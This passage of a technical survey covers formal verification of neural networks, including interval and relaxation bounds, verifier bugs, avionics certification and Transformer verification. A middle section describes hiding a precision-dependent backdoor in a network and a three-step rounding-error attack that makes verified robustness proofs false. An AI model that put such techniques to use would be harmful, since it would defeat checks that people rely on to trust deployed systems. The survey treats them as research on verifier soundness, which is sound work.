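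Correct shapes also guarantee little about the values a program computes. In the running example, changing b = x1 − x2 to b = x1 + x2 would raise the maximum of y from 2 to 4 without changing any shape.

### Type checkers and linters

Type systems can catch many of the same shape errors. *Compile-Time Tensor Shape Checking via Staged Shape-Dependent Types* (2026) makes shapes part of the types, as TorchLean does, so the compiler rejects mismatches.

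Most machine learning code is in Python, where programmers usually write tensor shapes in comments, according to a 2026 talk by the developers of Pyrefly, Meta's type checker. Pyrefly can now infer shapes in code that uses NumPy, JAX or PyTorch, a feature that its *Tensor Shapes* page describes as experimental. The inference relies on separate files that describe what each library function does to shapes, so an error in such a file could hide a mismatch. Ordinary type checking is already widely used, and PyTorch's developers run Pyrefly on their own core code.

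Linters search code for suspicious patterns and give no guarantee, so Urban and Miné do not count them as formal methods. *scicode-lint* lists several linters for machine learning, including dslinter, which has about 25 checks but no published accuracy figures. MLScent has 76 checks, but its developers never released it on the Python Package Index. The tool presented in *scicode-lint* uses patterns written by a language model to find mistakes in scientific method, but the paper concludes that traditional static analysis is currently more reliable for faults that precise rules can describe.

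### Labels and data quality

None of these methods can check whether the data matches reality. If someone labels a photograph of a cat as a dog, the program still uses the image, the shapes still match, and the training and test rows stay separate, so the analysis finds no error. The same applies if a sensor was faulty, a column mixes pounds and dollars, or the sample leaves out people the model will be used on. A script can check that an age lies between 0 and 120, but not that it is the person's real age.

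Some kinds of leakage also depend on what the data means. In target leakage, an input reveals the value the model is supposed to predict. For example, a model that predicts pneumonia might receive a column recording whether a doctor has already prescribed antibiotics for the disease. In group leakage, related rows, such as two scans of the same patient, are divided between the training and test sets. Urban and colleagues leave both to future work and suggest combining their method with an analysis of correlations in the data.

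No such plan exists for incorrect labels. Proofs of robustness to data poisoning can show that a limited number of incorrect labels would not change a prediction, but they do not identify which labels are wrong.

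## Why abstract interpretation became the most used technique

The notebook and table analyses in the previous section use the same theory as DeepPoly and PyRAT, so abstract interpretation has uses at every stage of the machine learning pipeline. Whether it is the most used technique depends on the task and on how broadly one defines abstract interpretation.

### What the literature surveys found

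Urban and Miné reported in 2021 that the large majority of methods used SMT solving, optimisation or abstract interpretation. They did not count how many papers used each.

The review by Newcomb and Ochoa allows a rough count. They searched four digital libraries for work published between 2020 and mid-2025, found 916 papers and kept 46. Each study appears in only one of their eight categories, even if it combines several methods:

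| Category | Studies |
|---|---|
| Reachability and over-approximation | 12 |
| SMT solving and abstraction refinement | 11 |
| Model checking | 9 |
| Runtime verification (monitoring a system while it runs) | 7 |
| MILP and integer programming | 4 |
| Shielding | 1 |
| Control barrier functions (safety scores for states) | 1 |
| Risk verification (statistical bounds from simulated runs) | 1 |

The first category is the closest to abstract interpretation and has one more study than SMT solving. The search terms probably lowered its share, because they included "model checking" and "runtime verification" but not "abstract interpretation" or "static analysis". A paper also had to mention testing or traditional verification, along with a phrase such as "safety-critical", which favours work on complete systems over work on bounding algorithms. The review left out preprints, where much machine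 learning research first appears.

Other evidence supports the claim for particular tasks. Twelve of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition prove properties of trained networks by over-approximation, and the leading certified training methods all use interval bounds. Most of the analyses of data preparation code described earlier also use abstract interpretation, although there are few of them.

The claim that abstract interpretation is the most used technique does not hold for policies that act over time. Newcomb and Ochoa list five studies under reinforcement learning policies, and none is in the over-approximation category. The claim also does not hold for exact answers on small networks, where tools must also split cases or call a solver.

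### How labels change the count

Many researchers who compute such bounds do not call their work abstract interpretation. In the competition report by Ladner and colleagues, only PyRAT's developers describe their tool as "abstract interpretation based". The α,β-CROWN team uses the term "linear bound propagation" instead.

These methods often differ only in name. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) calls DeepPoly "mathematically identical" to CROWN. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) puts zonotopes, linear bounds and Wong and Kolter's dual method into one framework. The dual method becomes Fast-Lin with one choice of slopes for the lower lines and CROWN with another. Salman and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, the relaxed problem and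 its dual have the same best value, so neither approach can give a tighter bound than the other.

If abstract interpretation includes everything its theory can describe, the definition also becomes too broad for "most used" to mean much. Urban and Miné present it as a unifying theory that can describe type systems, constraint programming, model checking and SMT solving. When the SMT search in the running example assumes a < 0, it reasons about half of the input square at once, so the assumption works like an abstract description of a set. Viewing the methods this way shows what each one leaves out and how to combine them soundly. Urban and Miné suggest using the theory to build one analyser for both ordinary code and the networks inside it.

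The 46 studies show how much depends on the definition:

| What counts as abstract interpretation | Studies |
|---|---|
| Studies that the review describes with that term | 2 |
| The whole over-approximation category | 12 |
| That category and four other studies that over-approximate | 16 |
| All studies of over-approximation, SMT solving and model checking | 32 |

Two of the other four studies run Marabou on a smaller network that over-approximates the original. The third adds interval bounds to an SMT encoding, and the fourth propagates polyhedra through a recurrent network.

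For comparing techniques, the most useful definition of abstract interpretation is any method that propagates sound set descriptions through a model, whatever its developers call it. By that definition, it is the most used technique for trained networks.

### Advantages that solvers share

Feed-forward networks have no loops, so abstract interpretation can analyze them in one pass without widening. Recurrent networks do have loops, and Urban and Miné describe a method for them that searches for an invariant and needs a form of widening to ensure the search ends. But the absence of loops in feed-forward networks helps SMT and MILP solvers just as much. It also removes one of abstract interpretation's main advantages on ordinary programs, the ability to find loop invariants automatically.

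Abstract interpretation also doesn't require users to annotate the network. They supply only the network and the property to check, whereas deductive verification, refinement and proof assistants usually require much more. This helps explain why those three families are rarer in machine learning, but not why abstract interpretation is used more than solvers, which don't need annotations either.

A third advantage is that a few operations are enough to build most networks. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, define feed-forward networks with seven constructions:

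- a constant
- multiplication by a constant
- addition
- an activation function
- copying a value
- running two networks in sequence
- running two networks side by side

Interval analysis needs only one short rule for each operation in fully connected, convolutional and residual networks. Transformers need more rules because they also multiply computed values by each other.

Solvers benefit from this simplicity too, but less when the activation function is smooth. Urban and Miné note that complete methods often accept only piecewise linear networks. A bounding tool can support a new function once someone has proved lower and upper bounds for it.

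### Cost and hardware

When Urban and Miné wrote their review, complete methods generally needed several hours for networks with hundreds or thousands of neurons, while incomplete methods needed at most a few minutes for networks with thousands.

Interval analysis takes especially little computation, roughly twice as much as running the network, because it needs two matrix multiplications per affine layer instead of one.

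Interval analysis takes about as much computation as running the network, but tighter domains take much more. DeepPoly's back-substitution for a single neuron can take about as many multiplications as one run of the whole network, so bounding all 1,800 neurons in a network with nine layers of 200 could take as much computation as hundreds of runs. This is still far less than solving a linear program for every neuron.

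Graphics cards make up for much of the extra computation in DeepPoly and similar tools, because they can process many neurons and cases in parallel. Star sets have benefited less. NNV ran its star-set analysis on the main processor and used the graphics card only for a separate method with probabilistic guarantees.

### Bounds inside other methods

Researchers who prefer solvers also have a reason to improve bound propagation, because solvers use the bounds it produces. MILP solvers depend on good neuron bounds, as the MIPVerify experiments showed, and Marabou keeps symbolic bounds that express each neuron in terms of the inputs.

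Bounds from abstract interpretation are also differentiable almost everywhere, which is why certified training uses them instead of solvers. α,β-CROWN uses the same property to tighten its bounds during verification.

Finally, the analysis can continue after an inconclusive answer. ReluVal, an early tool described by Urban and Miné, computes symbolic intervals and, if they are too loose, halves the range of the input that most influences the output. The error shrinks as the input ranges get smaller. ReluVal was about 200 times faster than Reluplex on the ACAS Xu networks, and its successor Neurify, which can also split ReLUs, was about 5,000 times faster. However, Marabou was faster than ReluVal on average when both ran on 64 processor cores.

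Bound propagation takes little compute and is useful inside other methods. These are the strongest of the reasons because they distinguish it from its main competitors. They also explain why the field accepted a technique that is often imprecise.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Most fast verifiers replace each activation function with a convex set, which contains the line segment between any two of its points. For a single ReLU with known input bounds, the smallest such set is Planet's triangle. Salman and colleagues call the best bound from these triangles the convex relaxation barrier, because no method that replaces each ReLU separately with a convex set can do better. In the running example, the barrier is y ≤ 3, although the true maximum is 2.

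To measure how much this matters in practice, they computed the best possible relaxation for real networks. They had to solve linear programs for every neuron, which took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

The table shows their results for three digit-recognition networks, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies after some allowed change. An attack gives a lower bound on this error, and the other three methods give upper bounds:

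| Training | Change per pixel | Attack | MILP, up to an hour per run | Best relaxation | Wong and Kolter's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.86% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the adversarially trained network, the best relaxation lowers the upper bound by about 10 percentage points, but the bound is still far above what MILP could prove. For the network with certified training, all the bounds are close together. Salman and colleagues therefore note that the barrier need not prevent certified training, because such training can find networks that suit the relaxation.

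A relaxation can get past the barrier by considering a neuron's inputs individually. A triangle relates p only to the sum a = x1 + x2. Since x1 is at most 1, we also know that p ≤ 1 + x2, and similarly that q ≤ 1 − x2. Adding these gives y ≤ 2, the exact bound, even though each inequality involves only one ReLU. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops a relaxation of this kind, and its fast algorithm outperformed the best possible triangle-based method in experiments.

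### Networks that intervals can and cannot verify

Another way to improve the bounds is to change the network without changing the function it computes. In the running example, y never exceeds 2, so this extra line has no effect on the output:

```
z = 2 - max(0, 2 - y)
```

Intervals give 0 to 4 for y, −2 to 2 for 2 − y, and 0 to 2 for z. The rewritten network therefore passes the check for y ≤ 2.5 with the simplest domain. But the extra ReLU does not help on some smaller boxes. Within distance 0.15 of (0.7, 0), for example, the interval bounds on z are 0.8 to 2, while the true range is 1.1 to 1.7.

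In *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) prove that for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any error δ > 0, some ReLU network has interval bounds within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum on every box in that region. Their proof cuts the function's range into thin horizontal slices and builds each slice from small bumps on a grid. Clipping keeps each slice's error within the slice's height, and only four slices can contribute to the total error.

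The theorem does not provide a training method, and its construction can be enormous. A grid with only two points per input would have 2⁷⁸⁴ points for an MNIST image. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang et al., 2020) extends the result to other activation functions and shows that no efficient general construction exists for any abstract domain.

Mirman and colleagues prove that for any ReLU network that classifies just three points on a line, there is a valid robustness property that intervals cannot prove. Their theorem covers every box around each point, including boxes that almost touch the region of a neighbouring point. The smaller the gap between the regions, the less error the analysis can tolerate. This result is compatible with the existence theorem because that theorem gives a different network for each allowed error, whereas here a single network must handle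 every gap.

Interval analysis faces a stricter limit on networks with one hidden layer, even when the regions are well separated. Suppose the points 2, 4, 6 and so on have alternating labels, and the network must be robust within distance α of each. A network with one hidden layer can meet this requirement, but interval analysis cannot prove that any such network does once there are at least 2/α + 5 points (rounded up), which is nine points for α = 0.5.

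Computers can represent only finitely many numbers, and therefore only finitely many boxes. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows that a floating-point network can match any rounded target function exactly for inputs between −1 and 1, with exact interval bounds on every box. So for any robust classifier on these inputs, some network makes the same decisions, and interval analysis can prove that network robust.

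These theorems suggest that certified networks have low accuracy more because suitable networks are hard to find at a practical size than because they do not exist. The theorems do not show that current training methods can overcome that difficulty.

### Limits of joint relaxations

Exact bounds over the real numbers are harder to get than approximate ones. Baader and colleagues proved in 2023 that no ReLU network can compute max(x, y) with triangle bounds that are exact on every box. For example, a network can compute the function as y + max(0, x − y). If x and y lie between 0 and 1, the triangle upper bound is (x + y + 1)/2, which can reach 1.5, but the true maximum is 1. This failure is surprising because max(x, y) never falls when x or y rises, so checking two corners of the box would give its exact range.

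Joint bounds on several neurons can handle this function, but they have limits too. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, give an example with x1 and x2 between −1 and 1:

```
u1  = max(0, -x1 - 1.5*x2 - 0.5)
u2  = max(0, -x1 + 1.5*x2 - 0.5)
out = |u1 - 1| + |u2 - 1|
```

Each absolute value stands for two more ReLUs. The network can produce (u1, u2) = (2, 0) and (0, 2), but not their midpoint (1, 1), because u1 + u2 is at most 1 whenever both are positive. The smallest true output is 1, but a convex description of this layer has to include the midpoint, where the output would be 0. So no method that relaxes each layer separately can prove that the output is at least 1, even if it treats all the neurons in a layer together.

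Mao and colleagues show that the error can be arbitrarily large and that the problem remains when a method relaxes any fixed number of layers jointly. Their first remedy is to add ReLUs that leave the function unchanged but make the joint bounds exact. Single-neuron relaxations cannot do this in general. Their second is to split the inputs into convex pieces, and joint relaxations need fewer pieces than single-neuron ones.

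Abstract interpretation can use non-convex descriptions. The exact star-set analysis keeps a union of convex sets, so it can exclude the point (1, 1), but the number of sets can grow exponentially.

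## From a proved model to running software

A proof about a program is useful only if it also holds for the machine code that runs. For conventional software, aircraft makers use a chain of tools to carry proofs through to the machine code, and Urban and Miné treat this chain as the standard for machine learning to match.

### The avionics tool chain

Avionics software must follow DO-178, an international standard that describes how to verify it. Traditional testing and review account for more than half the cost of development. The current version, DO-178C, and its supplement DO-333 allow developers to use formal methods for part of this work and emphasize sound ones. Results about source code do not count for the compiled program unless the compilation process is also certified.

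Aircraft makers use or plan to use these tools:

| Tool | What it shows | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Frama-C | Each C function meets its contract | No invalid pointers or overflows, and no two pointers to the same data |
| Astrée | The C program has no run-time errors | The compiler preserves the program's meaning |
| Fluctuat | Rounding errors in control code stay within limits | The same |
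| CompCert | The compiled program behaves like the C source | The source has no undefined behaviour |
| aiT and StackAnalyzer | The compiled program stays within its time and stack limits | Nothing about the source, because they analyse the compiled program |

One tool can prove what another assumes. Suppose Frama-C proves that a function returning (a + b)/2 never exceeds the larger of a and b, assuming that a + b does not overflow. Astrée then shows that no overflow occurs anywhere in the program, which also meets CompCert's requirement that the source be well defined. CompCert ensures that the results proved for the source also hold for the compiled program.

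A network verifier does the job of Frama-C in this chain, but usually no other tool checks its assumptions. One assumption is that the network file describes the program that runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* points out that common exchange formats hide number types and numerical optimisations. TorchLean avoids a separate export by defining the network once, but it still relies on the GPU code being correct. Verifiers also commonly assume exact arithmetic.

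### Rounding errors and hidden behaviour

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. It can therefore represent 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 and the next even number, but not the odd number between them. If ω stands for 2²⁴, then ω + 1 rounds back to ω:

```
ω + 1 - ω = 0    (32-bit, left to right)
ω + 1 - ω = 1    (64-bit, left to right)
ω - ω + 1 = 1    (either)
```

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use such sums to hide a backdoor in a network. A similar trick works in the running example with two extra lines:

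```
d = ω + 1 - ω
z = y + 3*(1 - d)
```

With real numbers, d is 1 and z equals y, so z ≤ 2.5 holds. A verifier that uses 64-bit arithmetic gets the same result. On a 32-bit device, d is 0 and z lies between 3 and 5, so the property fails for every input.

Szász and colleagues hid a backdoor of this kind in a digit-recognition network. The network was 98.11% accurate at one precision and 0.11% accurate at the other. They also built networks whose behaviour depends on the order of additions. One of these, run in PyTorch on a graphics card, was 98.11% accurate when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% accurate when it processed them one at a time.

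All eight verifiers tested, including MIPVerify, DeepPoly and β-CROWN, missed the precision backdoor. β-CROWN missed it in all three configurations tested. The verifiers had correctly bounded the output of the idealised network, which differed from the network that ran.

These attacks require control over the network's weights. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker who controls only the input can also contradict a proof. Their attack on MIPVerify has three steps:

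1. Darken an image until MIPVerify can only just prove that the network is robust around it.
2. Use the verifier to find the allowed change that brings the network closest to a wrong answer.
3. Add random changes of up to about 0.0000002 per pixel until rounding errors push the running network over the boundary.

They tried this on 64 images with five implementations of convolution and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. The Winograd algorithm, which is faster but has larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the successes. Ordinary images are rarely so close to the limit, so the success rate does not measure how often proofs fail in practice.

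CROWN could not prove robustness around any of the darkened digit images, so its looser bounds happened to protect it. But Jia and Rinard got CROWN to produce false robustness proofs too, with a specially built network. Verifiers often save time by merging ReLU layers that are always active with the next layer. The merged weights are mathematically equivalent to the originals but round differently, and the attack exploited this difference.

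### Bugs in verifiers

A verifier's code can also be wrong. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every property in a benchmark of vision Transformers, and no tool found a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) created *SoundnessBench*, a benchmark that can reveal such errors without a competing tool. They trained small networks to misclassify a chosen point near the edge of each allowed region, but to resist attacks elsewhere. They also included properties without planted counterexamples, so that developers could not assume every property was false. They then removed the counterexamples that strong attacks could find, which left 206 in 26 networks.

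Any proof of one of these 206 properties is false. The table shows how many false proofs each tool produced:

| Verifier | False proofs | Affected networks |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 | Two with average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 | The same two |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | Two vision Transformers and one tanh network |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | – |
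| PyRAT | 0 | – |

Neither PyRAT nor the 2024 version of Marabou supported the vision Transformers, so they faced fewer tests.

The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from auto_LiRPA, a library they both use to compute bounds. Average pooling slides a window over an image and averages the values inside it. The library's code treated the window as always moving by its own width, so it gave wrong bounds without a warning when the window moved by a different distance. Its developers have fixed the bug. Marabou's developers suspected a problem in how it interacts with the solver Gurobi, but did not find the exact cause.

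Agreement between two verifiers is weak evidence if they share a library. Proof certificates are more useful because a separate checker can reject a faulty proof.

### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues list the number of incorrect results or missing counterexamples for each tool in the regular track of the 2026 competition:

| Tool | Count | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
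| Agate | 955 | 661 on safeNLP, the rest on many other benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP and 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP and 4 on three other benchmarks |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on digit images with realistic distortions and 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | A benchmark called cGAN |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

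The other five tools had none. SAT ReLU consists of logic problems encoded as networks, and its author knows all the answers in advance.

The counts combine false proofs with a much less dangerous error, reporting a violation without a valid counterexample. Most of Agate's penalties are probably for the second kind. It received no credit for any counterexample, and its 661 penalties on safeNLP almost match the 662 false properties there. If Agate had wrongly proved nearly all of those, it should also have proved most of the 418 true ones, but it proved only 162.

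The α,β-CROWN team proposed the competition's version of SoundnessBench, the benchmark that exposed the tool's only error. Kaulen and colleagues explain that every property in the 2025 version was false. The 2026 version also includes true properties, and several tools proved 14 of them.

### What counts as a counterexample

Rounding also makes it harder to check counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the constraints, so a true property could be treated as false. In the running example, y ≤ 2 is true on the square. But if x1 may exceed 1 by 0.00001, the point (1.00001, 0) gives y = 2.00002. One tool could then prove the property while another received credit for a counterexample.

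Under the 2026 rules, the input must satisfy its constraints exactly. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program for executing networks, and ignore any output the tool reported. There are then three possible results:

- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and any tool that reported a proof gets a penalty.
- If the output violates the property only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the result does not count against a proof.
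- Otherwise, the counterexample is invalid.

For y ≤ 2, the point (0.999975, 0) falls into the middle group because its output is 1.99995. This rule makes the decisions reproducible, but ONNX Runtime also rounds its results. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a borderline counterexample may be valid in one implementation but not in another.

### Remedies and their costs

A verifier can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, as DeepZ and DeepPoly do. For ω + 1 − ω in 32-bit arithmetic, this gives the range 0 to 2, which includes both possible answers. The verifier then cannot prove z ≤ 2.5 in the backdoored example. That failure is correct for the 32-bit device but a false alarm for a 64-bit one.

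A range computed with outward rounding may not contain the result of adding the same numbers in a different order. If ω = 2²⁴, computing 1 + 1 + ω − ω from left to right is exact at every step in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, so the computed range contains only 2. A device that starts with ω and adds the ones one at a time loses both to rounding and returns 0.

Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are sound for the running network if the analysis uses the same precision, rounding and order of operations. The device must always use that order, which rules out many parallel implementations, and a new library or a different batch size may require a new proof. If the order can vary, the analysis has to account for the worst one. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard, and they show that sorting the numbers does not find it.

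A fixed order is easiest to achieve when the network runs as ordinary C code on a single processor core. Astrée, aiT and CompCert can then do the same jobs as they do for other software. The missing step is to prove that the C code, including its rounding, meets the network's specification, which is still difficult for software verifiers.

Jia and Rinard discuss three further options:

- **Exact arithmetic.** An exact solver would avoid rounding errors in the proof, but would probably be too slow. Its result would also apply only to a network that runs in exact arithmetic, which no deep learning library they knew of offered.
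- **Quantised networks.** Suppose all weights and neuron values are multiples of 1/16. Every product is then a multiple of 1/256, and so is every sum of products. If the implementation's error stays below 1/512, rounding to the nearest multiple of 1/256 removes it completely. The price is a less precise network, and there is less research on how to train and verify such networks.
- **A safety margin.** A user could prove robustness for changes of up to 0.1 and claim it only up to 0.09999. This needs almost no extra work but guarantees nothing, because the verifier's error may be larger than the margin.

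Consistency testing is the easiest remedy to add. Developers can run the deployed network and the verified model on the same inputs and compare the outputs. They can also check that sampled values lie within the verifier's bounds, as ACT does. Any mismatch reveals an error, but passing the tests doesn't rule out errors. For example, one of the order-based backdoors stayed inactive in all eight combinations of library, hardware and batch size that Szász and colleagues tried.

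### What certifying bodies accept

Proofs about conventional avionics code have a recognised role under DO-333. The corresponding rules for learned components are still in development.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published a concept paper with guidance for machine learning applications that assist people or work with them. The guidance sets objectives for developers but leaves the choice of tools and methods open. Developers can therefore use a formal proof as part of their evidence, but no set rule defines which proofs are enough.

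In November 2025, EASA followed this with its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, which contains draft specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025) reports that the proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and that a second proposal would apply the framework to specific areas of aviation in 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA was still working towards these area-specific requirements in September 2026.

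Industry is writing its own standard for developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning. SAE International and EUROCAE are producing it jointly, as ARP6983 and ED-324 respectively. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) expected to publish it in June 2026, but the page for EUROCAE's working group *WG-114* now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026. Supporting reports, including one on reinforcement learning, are due in June 2027. Until the standard is final, developers cannot rely on it to settle what role formal proofs will have.

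ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, describes how to select and apply formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It is not specific to aviation, and following it does not certify an aircraft system.

EASA and the avionics company Collins Aerospace also studied the use of formal methods in a 2023 report called ForMuLA (Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance). Its case study was a network that estimates how much longer a piece of aircraft equipment will last. The 2026 competition included a Collins benchmark for the same task, and seven tools decided all 62 of its properties. For networks of this size, showing that the proofs also hold for the software on the aircraft is now harder than proving the properties.

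## Writing specifications and scaling to large models

A proof shows only that a system meets its specification, and for many learned tasks nobody can write a complete specification. In March 2026, an NII Shonan Meeting on physical systems with learned components still counted constructing formal specifications and verification at scale among the open problems.

### Local robustness as a substitute

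A specification of the form "if x lies in D_in, then f(x) lies in D_out" is hard to write for a network that recognises pedestrians in a car's camera images. D_out is easy to define as the set of outputs that give "pedestrian" the highest score, but D_in would have to contain every image that shows a pedestrian, and no known formula over pixels describes that set. Engineers therefore take photographs that people have labelled and prove local robustness around each one. Ladner and colleagues use a query of this kind to explain what a competition instance is.

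Such a proof rules out every harmful change within the region, including attacks that nobody has thought of. It does not cover the next photograph. Distance in pixels is also a poor measure of what an image shows, and it can mislead in both directions:

- If a pedestrian in a black coat moves one pixel sideways in front of a white wall, the pixels along the edge of the coat change from 0 to 1 or back. The new image is far outside a region of radius 0.1, although a person would hardly notice the difference.
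- At night, a distant pedestrian may be only 0.02 brighter than the background. A region of radius 8/255, or about 0.03, then also contains the same scene without the pedestrian. A network that gives one answer throughout the region is robust, but wrong about one of the two images.

### Generated images, pairs of runs and physics

Researchers have three partial answers. One is to describe the inputs with a generative model, a network that turns a few numbers into an image. In the competition's cGAN benchmark, those numbers are the distance to a car ahead and four others that vary the scene. A generator produces the image, a second network estimates the distance from it, and the estimate has to be close to the input distance. The verifier handles five inputs instead of thousands of pixels, and the property is about distance on the road. But the proof covers only images that the generator can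 produce, and it can't show that real roads look like them.

Another approach is to compare several runs, which requires no definition of a correct output. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) addresses global robustness, a property of pairs of inputs anywhere in the input space. In the running example, any two inputs in the square within ε of each other give values of y within 2ε of each other. To prove this, a tool has to track the difference between the two runs directly, as it does for compressed networks.

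Decisions are harder to treat this way. Any network that has a continuous score and outputs both "high" and "low" must switch between them somewhere, so some pair of close inputs gets different outputs. A usable definition must exempt inputs near the switch. Fairness properties also compare runs, and NNV3, the tool described by Tumlin and colleagues, reports the share of inputs for which it can certify that changing a sensitive attribute does not change the prediction.

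Physics and geometry supply properties that don't depend on labelled examples. Tumlin and colleagues verify networks that predict voltages in a power grid, where engineers already know which voltages are acceptable. But a proof about the predictions doesn't show that the real grid will behave as predicted.

*Perception with Guarantees* (2026) uses geometry to bound a camera's position and orientation from an image. To take distance alone, suppose a target is 2 metres wide and the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. If the target's width in the image is certain to be between 98 and 102 pixels, its distance is between 19.6 and 20.4 metres. The method relies on the target having a known shape, so the original problem remains for objects without one, such as pedestrians.

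### From sentences to boxes of numbers

Text is made of discrete tokens, so it can't be varied by small amounts the way a pixel's brightness can. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) estimates that there are about 10⁹⁰ possible inputs of 20 tokens. Verifiers therefore work with embeddings, the vectors that represent words or sentences inside a model.

The safeNLP benchmark does this for whole sentences. It grew out of the research programme that Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *NLP verification*, develop into a general method for certifying language classifiers. One of its two classifiers recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other recognises medical questions. Both tasks matter for safety, because a chatbot should not claim to be human and may need to refer a medical question to a professional. The steps are:

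1. Take a sentence and produce variants of it, for example with typing errors or different wording.
2. Convert each version into an embedding with an existing language model, and reduce it to 30 numbers.
3. Enclose the resulting points in a box.
4. Prove that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box.

The classifier in step 4 has about 4,000 parameters, so verification is feasible. The difficulty is in step 3. Most points in the box correspond to no sentence, so a counterexample may be meaningless. The box may also contain a sentence with a different meaning, which makes the property itself wrong. Or it may leave out a paraphrase that nobody generated. This is the embedding gap again, and it is wider than for a controller because no formula converts a box of embeddings back into a set of sentences.

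### How attention loosens the bounds

To cover the language model too, a verifier has to propagate bounds through a Transformer. Its attention layers compute a score for each pair of tokens by multiplying a query vector by a key vector. Both vectors depend on the input, whereas an affine layer multiplies its input by a fixed matrix. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer outputs a weighted average of value vectors.

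A small example shows the effect. Let one entry of the query be q = 1 + t and the matching entry of the key be k = 1 − t, with t between −0.1 and 0.1. The product is 1 − t², which barely changes:

| Description of q and k | Range of q·k | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals | 0.81 to 1.21 | 0.40 |
| One plane above the product and one below | 0.99 to 1.03 | 0.04 |
| Polynomials in t | 0.99 to 1 | 0.01 |

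With separate intervals, the error then grows at each stage:

1. **Score.** In GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, each score adds up 64 products and divides by 8. If all 64 are like the one above, the computed range is 6.48 to 9.68, while the true range is 7.92 to 8.
2. **Softmax.** Suppose there are two tokens with such scores. The computed scores can differ by 3.2, so the weight on the first token could be anything from 0.04 to 0.96. The true weight is between 0.48 and 0.52.
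3. **Average.** If both value vectors contain a 1 in some position, the output there is exactly 1. An analysis that forgets that the weights add up to 1 gets a range of 0.08 to 1.92.
4. **Depth.** The next block starts from this range, and GPT-2 small has 12 blocks. If each made the range three times too wide, the last would be about 530,000 times too wide.

In practice, the ranges stop growing earlier, because Transformers repeatedly rescale their vectors. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that rescaling a vector of d numbers keeps each within ±√(d − 1), before a learned scale factor. For GPT-2 small, with d = 768, this limit is about ±27.7. But the limit holds for any input, so once a verifier's ranges reach it, they contain no information about the input sentence.

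Researchers have improved each stage. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) starts from planes like those in the table, and describes Transformer verification as still "at a very early stage". Huang, Wei and colleagues, in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, propose two adjustable linear domains for the products. Zhang and colleagues use polynomials and also retain the constraint that the weights add up to 1. In one of their examples, three weights lie in the ranges 0.5–0.7, 0.3–0.5 and 0.2–0.4. Based on the ranges alone, the second could equal the first. But because the weights add up to 1, and the first is at least 0.5 and the third at least 0.2, the second can be at most 0.3, so the first is always the largest.

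*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) calculates the exact minimum of the softmax-weighted average when each score has its own range. At the minimum, the tokens with the smallest values have their highest possible scores and the others have their lowest. Once the tokens are sorted by value, only the cut-off between the two groups is unknown, so 49 tokens leave 50 cases to compare instead of 2⁴⁹. In the example above, the method finds that the output is exactly 1.

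Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested it on small image classifiers that treat patches of a picture as tokens. For telling 0 from 1, with 16 patches and pixel changes of up to 0.03, the share of correctly classified images that could be certified rose from 20.3% to 77.8%. With all ten digits, it rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. In a separate test on artificial attention problems, the certified share fell from 18% with 4 tokens to 0.7% with 16, and to 0 with 32 or more. They also prove that no method can get a better bound from separate score ranges alone, so further progress has to come from keeping the relationships between scores, or between scores and values.

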